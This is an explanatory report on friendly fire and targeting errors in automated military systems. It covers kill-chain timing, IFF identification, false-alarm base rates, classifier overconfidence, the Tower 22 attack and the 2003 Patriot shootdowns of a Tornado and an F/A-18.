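# Friendly Fire and Misallocated Weapons When Military AI Outpaces Human Oversight

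## What does it mean for a military system to act faster than people can check it?

Friendly fire, also called fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces in the belief that they are the enemy. It is much older than computers. On the night of 11 July 1943, during the invasion of Sicily, American gunners on ships and ashore shot down 23 American transport aircraft. Machines have since taken over much of the work between noticing an object and firing at it. Air-defence systems can pick out, rank and attack incoming missiles in seconds, and newer software helps military staffs prepare strikes on hundreds of targets a day. A person usually remains involved in both, but may not be able to catch a mistake at that speed.

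A system acts faster than people can check it when a proper check takes longer than the period when stopping the weapon would still help. Whether this happens depends on circumstances as much as on the machine. A crew that can easily check one unknown aircraft may be unable to keep up with twenty objects on the same equipment.

The broadest term for the resulting mistakes is "targeting error", which means an attack on a person or object that the commander would have spared had he known what it was. It is called friendly fire if the victims are on his own side, but a targeting error can also kill civilians. The nearest official term is "unintended engagement". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's main directive on such weapons, applies it to force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". That wording fits poorly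 when planners deliberately choose a building from an outdated file. They meant to hit the building but were wrong about what it was, so the strike is still a targeting error.

Misallocation means sending weapons, sensors or forces to the wrong target or place, so they are unavailable where they are needed. It doesn't always hurt anyone directly, but a battery that fires two interceptors at a false radar target has two fewer for the next real missile.

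In air defense, a false alarm is a friendly, neutral or non-existent object classed as hostile, and a leaker is a hostile missile or drone that gets through. A crew that wants more proof before it fires will usually have fewer false alarms and more leakers. The Department of Defense openly accepts this tradeoff. In its directive, it asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and rules out preventing them by never firing.

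### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the decision to fire at a target and the firing itself. Military writers call the whole sequence of steps around it the kill chain. For a ship or ground battery under air attack, the kill chain runs roughly as follows.

1. **Detect.** The radar receives an echo, and software judges whether it stands out from waves, birds and noise. Operators choose where the radar looks and how sensitive it is, but they do not inspect the raw echoes.
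2. **Track.** Software joins successive echoes into a track, its running record of one object with position, speed and presumed identity. An operator who notices that two tracks have merged can correct them.
3. **Classify.** The system works out what kind of thing the object is (a missile, a jet, a helicopter) from its speed, height and flight path.
4. **Identify.** Now the question is whose it is. The system sends an IFF query ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It also compares the track with those arriving over a data link, a network on which units share tracks and their own positions. A person can add what the machine lacks, such as a radio call from a returning pilot.
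5. **Decide.** Software ranks the threats and recommends a weapon. Formal human approval, where the rules demand it, nearly always sits here.
6. **Fire.** The weapon launches and guides itself or follows commands from the ground. With some weapons the crew can still break off the attack in flight.
7. **Assess.** Sensors show whether the target is gone, and the crew or the software chooses whether to shoot again.

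By step five the person sees a symbol on a screen, and software has produced nearly all the information behind it. The Pentagon's directive allows this even for a weapon that may attack only what an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile.

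Engineers often treat the chain as a product of probabilities. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, did so for a destroyer facing an anti-ship cruise missile:

P(kill) = P(detection) × P(engagement, if detected) × P(kill, if engaged)

In one of his worked trees, the probabilities are 0.826, 0.901 and 0.955, which give the ship a 71 percent chance of destroying the missile with one shot. To simplify the calculation, Smith assumed that a ship that detects a missile also classifies it correctly as a threat. This is reasonable for estimating whether missiles get through. But a friendly aircraft can enter the same chain, and then the outcome depends on whether the system classifies it correctly. Once the system has labelled the aircraft hostile, each later step that works well makes the crew's death more likely.

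### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually distinguish three positions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a person stops it in time. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets after launch and nobody can intervene.

The practical difference between in-the-loop and on-the-loop systems is what happens when the operator does nothing. If a distracted or overloaded operator fails to respond, an in-the-loop system doesn't fire and an incoming missile gets through, while an on-the-loop system fires even if the target is friendly.

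The Pentagon uses different terms. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" with the directive's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones. The phrase "human in the loop" was absent from Pentagon policy for years, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the April 2026 targeting doctrine now uses the phrase to describe current practice and looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

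Whether a weapon's operator is in, on or out of the loop is often a matter of policy. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Full autonomy dates back at least to the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself.

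None of these labels guarantees that the person can judge anything. A contributor to The Cipher Brief argued in a 2026 opinion piece that a reviewer who redoes the machine's analysis loses the time the machine saved, while one who doesn't adds little safety. In a fast operation, the reviewer can only do a sanity check, looking at whether the targets resemble the kind one would expect. But a reviewer who knows something the system doesn't, such as that a friendly patrol has just moved into the area, can stop a bad shot without redoing the analysis. Someone has to get that information to the right desk in time, and a person who sees only the machine's output won't have it.

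Information can also become outdated after a person checks it. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A person had time to think before choosing the target, but the formation he chose no longer exists. The definitions don't make clear whether the drones should now hunt for single tanks nearby.

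The directive defines weapons with a human on the loop as those in which operators can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon with a stop button doesn't meet that definition if nobody can reach the button in time, even if the manual says a human is on the loop.

### A ninety-second budget

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar at long range. If it travels at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and the radar first detects it at 27 km, there are 90 seconds for all seven steps. These assumptions are reasonable. Defencyclopedia's *How to Shoot Down Anti-Ship Missiles Part 2* (2014), a blog article used here only as a plausibility check, puts first detection at about 30 km, with 60 to 120 seconds to react. It gives 20 to 40 seconds for supersonic missiles.

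In an example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a missile travelling at the speed of sound comes 3.43 km closer during the ten seconds a defence needs to react. The crew also has far less than the full 90 seconds to think, because the interceptor's flight and a check of the result have to fit into the same period.

The table compares a crew that needs 30 seconds from first detection to launch with one that needs 60. Both times are assumptions, as are the interceptor's average speed of 900 metres a second and the ten seconds needed to assess each shot before the next launch.

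| Event | Launch after 30 s | Launch after 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| First launch | 30 s, missile at 18 km | 60 s, missile at 9 km |
| First intercept | 45 s, at 13.5 km | 68 s, at 6.8 km |
| Second launch | 55 s, missile at 10.5 km | 78 s, missile at 3.8 km |
| Second intercept | 64 s, at 7.9 km | 81 s, at 2.8 km |
| Third launch | 74 s, missile at 4.9 km | no time left |
| Third intercept | 78 s, at 3.7 km | no time left |

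The second crew spends an extra half minute checking, so it can fire only two shots instead of three. Both crews still have the ship's last-resort gun, which has a range of 1.5 km according to Smith's list of a destroyer's weapons. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in five seconds.

Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a February 2024 *60 Minutes* broadcast about American warships under attack from the Houthis, the militia that controls part of Yemen. The captain of the destroyer USS *Mason* said he could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes out, which gave him "9 to 15 seconds" to decide what to do. The day before the reporters came aboard, another destroyer had used its gun to stop a cruise missile a mile away. The *Mason*'s captain was confident that a practised crew could manage. Nine seconds is enough to confirm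 a judgement that training, radar and software have already prepared, but hardly enough to question where the identification came from.

Navies automated missile defense because a ship that waited for a slow human check would lose some engagements that a faster ship would win. Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argued that sea-skimming missiles near a cluttered coast could overburden existing sensors, and listed more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control among the remedies.

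### When the list sets the pace

A planned strike on a building has no such deadline. The building stays where it is, so planners can in principle spend a week on the decision. They hurry only when someone has ordered a certain number of strikes by a certain hour.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute, cites claims that American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Spread evenly, that is one target every 86 seconds, almost exactly the time the ship had for its missile. The two cases are only partly comparable, because many people work on targets at once and staffs may have prepared some of the targets long before. A better measure of the time for each check is the total hours reviewers work divided by the number of targets. Assuming twelve-hour shifts, 40 reviewers would have about 29 minutes for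 each of 1,000 targets, and ten reviewers would have about seven.

A commander can double the time for each check by halving the target list or finding more reviewers, but a destroyer captain cannot slow an incoming missile. Some cases fall in between, such as a mobile launcher that will drive off within the hour, but for most buildings the shortage of time results from commanders' own decisions. More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the underlying data. According to RUSI, faulty historical data appear to have led to the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

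### Rules, recognition and language models

The term "military AI" covers systems that work and fail in quite different ways. The oldest kind is rule-based automation. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, and Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for warships, compare each tracked object with criteria that engineers wrote in advance, such as a certain speed, a certain angle of descent, and no answer to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Such a system can be badly wrong, but investigators can afterwards find the rule that the object satisfied and judge whether it was sensible.

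Engineers build machine-learned recognition without such a list, by training a model on many labelled examples, often images, until it sorts new ones well enough. According to Just Security, the quadcopters Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 carried software of this type so they could pick out targets after losing the radio link, though operators had chosen the target groups. A recognition model may do very well on scenes like those in its training data but poorly on a vehicle under unfamiliar camouflage, and there may be no single faulty line to find.

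Language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, are the newest AI tools in military planning. They work within decision-support systems, software that proposes targets, priorities or plans and leaves the decision to a person. RUSI refers to reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings intelligence and targeting tools together on one screen. RUSI judges that it remains unclear how closely people supervised the AI tools in Iran. A language model can summarise a file inaccurately, and a hurried reader may miss the errors because the summary reads fluently.

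Most of the accidents that official investigators have examined in detail, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, involved rule-based systems. The findings about how people behave when they have seconds to act and have learned to trust a screen probably apply to newer systems too, because the people are much the same. The findings about why the machine was wrong apply less well, because studying a bad classification rule does little to help engineers predict how an image model will fail, and even less to help them predict how a language model will fail when summarising an old intelligence file.

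## How does an automated system mistake a friend for an enemy?

An air-defence system infers whose side an aircraft is on from the aircraft's flight path, its answer to a coded query, the position friendly forces report for it, and whether it keeps to agreed routes. A friendly aircraft can fail any of these tests, and the software may then treat it as unknown or hostile.

In their air-defence doctrine, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe two ways to identify an aircraft. Positive identification uses evidence about the object itself, such as an IFF reply, a position report or a visual sighting. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft follows the airspace rules. One that does counts as friendly, while one that breaks them may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. The edition cited here appears to predate the April 2023 edition mentioned in the U.S. Air Force's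 *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

Patriot, Aegis and some other systems can assign identities automatically. According to the doctrine, this saves work and time in a crowded sky, but it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

### The coded query

Radar let crews detect aircraft at night and through cloud, but it showed friend and enemy as the same kind of blip. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, part of a 1993 study for the US Congress, describes an early British remedy. In 1937 engineers ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of each of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off in a regular pattern, so that the aircraft's radar echo pulsed. This worked well for single aircraft, but the pulses from a group would have run together, and the British never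 adopted the method.

In modern IFF, an interrogator on the ship or at the battery sends a query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers. Civilian air traffic control works in much the same way. The reply adds identity and altitude to what would otherwise be plain lines moving across a controller's screen (European Security & Defence, 2022). The military version adds encryption, and the codes change often. According to BAE Systems' product page, *Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, the company's cryptographic computer needs a new key every day.

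A friendly aircraft can stay silent for many reasons. The pilot may have switched the transponder off, the transponder may have broken down, or someone may have loaded the wrong key. The fault can also lie in the interrogator. The operator can't tell these cases apart, or distinguish them from an enemy aircraft with no transponder. Silence is therefore poor evidence of an enemy, even though a valid reply is good evidence of a friend. The reason for the silence can be hard to establish even afterwards. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, an early report on a March 2026 incident, left open whether the American jets had their IFF on.

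The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied the Patriot missile system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that Mode 4, the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system of the time, "performed very poorly". Mode 4 had also done badly in many training exercises, so the panel was not surprised, but it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. In November 2001, sixteen months before the invasion, the Pentagon's Joint Requirements Oversight Council had issued a memorandum telling the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures and capabilities, according to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002).

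Its successor, Mode 5, fixes some of this. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), each transponder waits a short random time before replying. This keeps replies from aircraft flying close together from overlapping, which was the problem with the British wire. The report says a shooter can also send a final "lethal interrogation" just before firing, which a Mode 5 transponder answers even if the pilot has left it in standby.

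In a large test off the US East Coast in June 2013, however, neither Patriot nor Aegis could make full use of the lethal interrogation. Aegis could not join the exercise on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems also couldn't pass Mode 5 identities over Link 16, the main American data link, because the services had not all installed the same version of the message standard. A better radio signal would not have fixed either problem. These results are more than a decade old, and the services were already planning software fixes.

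### Flight path and radar signature

Without a reply, the software has to rely more on how the object moves. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile flies towards a radar by homing in on its signal. The rules for recognising these patterns need a margin because missiles vary and radar measurements are imprecise. A friendly jet descending quickly towards a base beside the battery can fall within that margin. In the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot classified coalition aircraft as missiles of both kinds.

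Radar can identify an aircraft's type of engine as well as its position and speed. The spinning blades inside a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the echo, in a pattern that differs between engine types. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that quite different aircraft can share an engine, as the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport do. Radars with much shorter pulses, which engineers were still developing in 1993, were expected to show the aircraft's shape. But an aircraft's echo from the side is very different from its echo from the front, so the software would need a catalogue of echoes from every potentially hostile type of aircraft at every angle.

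These methods are still worth having, because they can provide evidence that an aircraft is hostile. IFF can only confirm friends.

### Tracks, positions and corridors

Friendly aircraft can report their positions over a data link, and the software must match each report with a radar track. Suppose a jet flies at 250 metres a second and its last report is 12 seconds old. The jet is now 3 km from the reported position. If the software accepts a match only within 2 km, the screen shows the jet twice, as a friend at the reported position and as an unidentified object at its actual position. The software can narrow the gap by projecting the old position forward, which works until the pilot turns. Engineers can also widen the limit, but then the software may label an enemy aircraft near the reported position as friendly.

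A system can also confuse two aircraft when their radar tracks merge. If a radar plane follows an aircraft from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that the aircraft is hostile. But if it passes close to a friendly aircraft, the radar may detect only one object, and once the two separate, the system can't determine which came from the enemy airfield. The same problem arises when an aircraft disappears behind a mountain. Software can also join unrelated echoes into a track for an aircraft that doesn't exist.

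Some procedures deliberately apply one aircraft's identity to others flying near it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this formation assessment and describe it as "guilt by association". It saves time when twenty aircraft arrive together, but a friendly jet that strays too close to an enemy formation can be labelled hostile, and an enemy that stays close to a friendly formation can be labelled friendly.

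All this matching requires the systems to exchange their tracks. The Defense Science Board found that in Iraq the necessary links and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", and a Patriot battery could be very much on its own. People tended to assume that Patriot, airborne radar planes and Aegis ships exchanged tracks routinely.

Air defenses can identify aircraft by where they fly. Commanders reserve a strip of sky for ground-based missiles and treat anything that enters it as hostile, except in undefended corridors where friendly aircraft may cross. An enemy who watches the traffic will soon find these corridors, so commanders have to move them often, and a friendly pilot using an outdated map looks hostile. Soldiers who aim by eye often can't see where a corridor ends, so the Joint Chiefs advise planners to keep corridors out of those soldiers' range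 where possible.

Patriot made this harder because its range is so long that in Europe it would have covered most of the airspace that fighters also needed. During the 1991 Gulf War, commanders avoided this problem by forbidding Patriot to fire at aircraft. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, friendly aircraft strayed into the army's air-defence areas many times and no ground unit shot one down, but Patriot also played essentially no part in defence against aircraft.

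### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The quality of the equipment determines how often a friendly aircraft sets off an alarm. But the chance that a particular alarm is false also depends on the mix of friendly and enemy aircraft in the sky. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that when one side dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random probably belongs to that side.

Iraq in 2003 was an extreme case. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days and about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by individual aircraft). It called this "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", though those counts give about 4,600 to 1.

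Assume that the system detects every missile. If M is the number of missiles, S the number of friendly sorties and f the number of false alarms per sortie, then

share of alarms that are real = M / (M + S × f)

The false-alarm rates in the table are assumed, and so is the heavier attack in the last row.

| Missiles | Friendly sorties | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
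| 9 | 41,000 | 1 per 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 69% |
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 18% |
| 900 | 41,000 | 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 96% |

The last two rows describe the same equipment with the same settings. A crew that fired at every alarm would attack its own side more than four times out of five in the war with nine missiles, but would nearly always be right in the war with 900. For even 95 percent of alarms to be correct with nine missiles, the system could raise only one false alarm per 87,000 sorties.

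That is a very demanding standard, especially because many batteries can observe the same aircraft. The Board said that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each of the 60 units had observed every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and the 41 false alarms in the second row would mean one error per 60,000 observations. A test on a few thousand flights could easily miss a fault that rare.

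Requiring several clues to agree makes false alarms less likely, but only if the clues fail independently. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 50 doesn't answer the IFF query and one in 200 flies enough like a missile to satisfy the rules. If these are unrelated, both happen once in 10,000 sorties, as in the first row. If the battery's interrogator breaks down, no aircraft answers and the rate rises to one in 200, and the crew might see no sign of the change. Over the whole month, this would produce 205 false alarms, and only 4 percent of all alarms would be real.

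Tightening the rules can also let missiles through. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms from one per 1,000 sorties to one per 10,000, but causes the system to miss 5 percent of missiles. In either war it prevents about 37 false alarms. With nine missiles, it misses about half a missile on average, which looks like a good trade unless the missile carries a chemical warhead. With 900 missiles it misses 45, and few commanders would accept that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff openly accept that under a mass attack, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and risk more friendly fire to stop a missile getting through. A setting that is sensible in one war can therefore be dangerous in the next, so someone has to notice that the war has changed.

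The calculation omits several factors. It treats every sortie as equally risky, although a jet returning low past a battery is in more danger than one flying high and far away. It ignores alarms from tracks that don't correspond to any aircraft. It keeps the number of friendly sorties constant in a war with a hundred times as many missiles, when many aircraft would probably be grounded or destroyed. It also doesn't account for crews holding fire after an alarm. Patriot fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents in 2003, or about once per 20,000 sorties, but the crews may have seen and dismissed other false alarms.

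The US Army has since restricted Patriot's automatic mode. By about 2020, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. They could use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically used automatic. This protects a friendly jet as long as the software recognises it as an aircraft, but if the software classifies it as a ballistic or anti-radiation missile, Patriot can still fire on it automatically.

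### When the classifier learned from examples

Machine-learned classifiers do best on cases that resemble their training data, and many cases in war don't. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research cited by Brookings, argued that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and test such systems.

The most often quoted accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, show that its performance depends heavily on conditions. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. At those rates, Maven would misidentify about 400 of 1,000 objects in average conditions, and the analysts would misidentify 160. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

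These figures are out of date and should not be used to describe the current system. They also don't break down Maven's mistakes by type. Missing a hidden launcher and labelling a friendly truck as a launcher both lower accuracy, but only the second can lead directly to friendly fire.

Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it would do better in a large offensive against targets in the open. Decoys cause false alarms by reproducing the features that the classifier relies on, even if they wouldn't fool a person. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the same weakness in radar recognition in 1993. An enemy who knew which features the software used could hide or alter them,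 so the algorithms had to stay secret, even from some allies. But allies who can't examine the software can't check whether it recognises their vehicles.

Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each label, and an operator may take "90 percent" to mean that nine out of ten such labels are right. That is true only if engineers have checked the scores against actual results in similar conditions. Many classifiers divide 100 percent among the categories they were trained on. A classifier trained only on tanks, trucks and launchers has to label a combine harvester as one of the three, and it may give "launcher" a high score if the harvester looks a little like a launcher and nothing like the others.

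In 2021, the US Air Force found that an experimental targeting AI was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90 percent, according to Major General Daniel Simpson. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and he blamed the training data. Such a score is worse than none because it encourages operators to skip checks where they are most needed.

A system can correctly identify a vehicle's type and still mistake which side it is on. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical coalition unit driving a Soviet-designed T-72 tank, which a model labels hostile with 89 percent confidence because every T-72 in its training data belonged to the enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, allies and enemies did use some of the same types of equipment. To identify the coalition tank as friendly, the system would need other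 information, such as a position report from the unit.

### Tower 22

The same weaknesses can also make an enemy look like a friend. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that many friendly small drones carry no IFF and look similar or identical to hostile ones. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. Mistaken identity was one of the first explanations. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two anonymous officials who said that nobody had tried to shoot down the attacking drone because an American drone was returning to the base at the same time.

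Other officials soon contradicted this, saying in a later report in The Spokesman-Review that the drone had probably flown too low to detect. Investigators were still working, and both accounts were provisional.

The Army's investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in heavily redacted form, does not fully support either account. At 5:30 in the morning, the night crew was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later, the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the friendly drone, and the base's powerful camera stayed pointed at it. The explosion came at 5:35. Crew members told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

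The radar detected something, but the investigators did not find that the crew mistook it for the returning American drone. That drone distracted the crew, and the attackers may have timed the attack for that reason. The investigators blamed the crew for failing to "interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". They also found tired people working twelve-hour shifts, confusion about who could give orders, and radars that did not identify whether an object was a drone.

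A correct identification might not have stopped the drone. Tower 22 had electronic jammers but no weapon that could shoot a drone down, and Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had refused a request for such a weapon four months earlier. But the crew had four minutes, which was enough time to order everyone to take cover and more than twice as long as a destroyer has against a sea-skimming missile. The object stayed unidentified because nobody looked into it, not because the machine was too fast for the crew.

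## What went wrong in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, and the pilot of another friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot radar. Three airmen died. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its crews were there to stop ballistic missiles, and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles aimed at their radars. Nine ballistic missiles threatened areas under Patriot's protection, and the board counted eight successful defences and one probable success. The two aircraft that Patriot shot down became targets because its software classified them as missiles.

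### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of Royal Air Force jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March (late on 22 March, Greenwich time). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An IFF query got no response, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, launched. The Tornado's pilot had just begun his descent when the Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing him and his navigator instantly.

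The crew had only a minute to decide because the jet had been misclassified as a missile. A crew has to fire at an incoming missile before it arrives, but can usually keep watching an unidentified aircraft. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) put the jet about 16 miles from the battery.

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew launched the missile, and Brookings describes the crew as acting on the computer's recommendation. The case therefore doesn't fit the account in a War on the Rocks article, which is that the Army ran its Patriots in an "automated mode" that let them fire without human intervention. The inquiry may have added to the confusion by calling the battery "autonomous", but it meant that the battery was operating without a direct link to its battalion.

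The inquiry named eight contributory factors. The table groups them by the safeguard that failed.

| Safeguard | What went wrong | What the inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | It gave no reply, probably because of a power failure | A reply would have prevented the launch |
| The battery's unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had no codes loaded | This made the accident more likely |
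| Criteria for recognising a missile | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | They should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat |
| Firing rules | They allowed self-defence against anything classified as such a missile | They were too weak to protect a misclassified aircraft |
| Training and firing doctrine | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | With a delay, the software would probably have reclassified the jet |
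| Link to the battalion | The communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew |
| Routes and instructions | Planners had not allowed for the Patriot positions, and guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | The Tornado might otherwise have taken a different route |

The IFF fault was hard to notice. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and it worked. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The navigator had checked his switches at the right times, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The crew could not use the procedure for returning without IFF because they didn't know they needed it.

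All coalition aircraft used the unencrypted Mode 1, so the missing codes would have provided a second way to recognise friendly aircraft. They may not have helped in this case, because the Tornado would not have answered in either mode if the power failure disabled its whole transponder.

The missing IFF reply also misled the crew because it seemed to confirm the symbol marking the object as a hostile missile. Patriot's software had already used the lack of a reply as one of the signs for choosing that symbol, so it wasn't independent confirmation.

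Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times. Every alarm of this type was therefore false, however good the radar was. The crew could not have known that on the third day of the air campaign, but their superiors could have told them how likely such an attack was. The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but mainly on generic threats and not on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), a retrospective by an Indian Air Force officer, quotes an American Patriot platoon leader who called the air battles in training unrealistic and said so much happened at once that "all it trains you to do is just react".

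British and American officials emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence and said that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". Both sides agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, which clears the soldiers but suggests the rules were flawed. The British inquiry listed those rules among the causes.

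The RAF's remedies dealt mainly with the aircraft. The head of its Strike Command recommended that every crew test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers change the cockpit warning to come on for every type of IFF failure.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. An unnamed defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

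This time the pilot misidentified the battery. The Defense Science Board recorded that he thought it was an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, defended him in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, saying the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known that it was a Patriot.

It is unclear how close the battery came to firing. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for a launch. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, claimed that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic, and that the software then recognised the F-16 as friendly. StrategyPage gave no source, so its claim cannot settle what the display showed or whether anyone was watching it. There is also no reliable account of how long the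 crew or the pilot had to decide.

Other pilots had similar scares. The air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reported that after a Patriot locked on to them, several crews had to turn hard, release chaff to confuse its radar, and make frantic calls to radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. A pilot in that position can't wait long to find out whose radar it is, especially after hearing that a Patriot has just destroyed a Tornado.

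The strike also gives some idea of what the battery that shot down the Tornado would have risked by waiting. A real anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot radar, and the crew survived. One lucky case doesn't show that holding fire is safe, and a battery without its radar can't protect anyone from the next ballistic missile. But the choice on 23 March was between a possible hit on the battery and the possible death of a friendly aircrew, and the battery crew's training had mostly prepared them for the threat to the battery.

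### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* on 2 April when a Patriot battery fired two missiles at his aircraft near Karbala in central Iraq, killing him. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, the soldiers involved were in contact with their command centre.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described a summary of the investigation that Central Command released twenty months after the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the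 same hostile missile", and the centre then ordered the launch. The summary did not explain why the jet had looked like a missile.

*AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a report for the Navy by the research organisation CNA, describes the decision differently. According to Lewis, the system identified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Lewis uses the case as an example of excessive trust in a machine. Central Command's summary suggests that the soldiers also trusted one another's reports, which seemed to confirm the machine's output.

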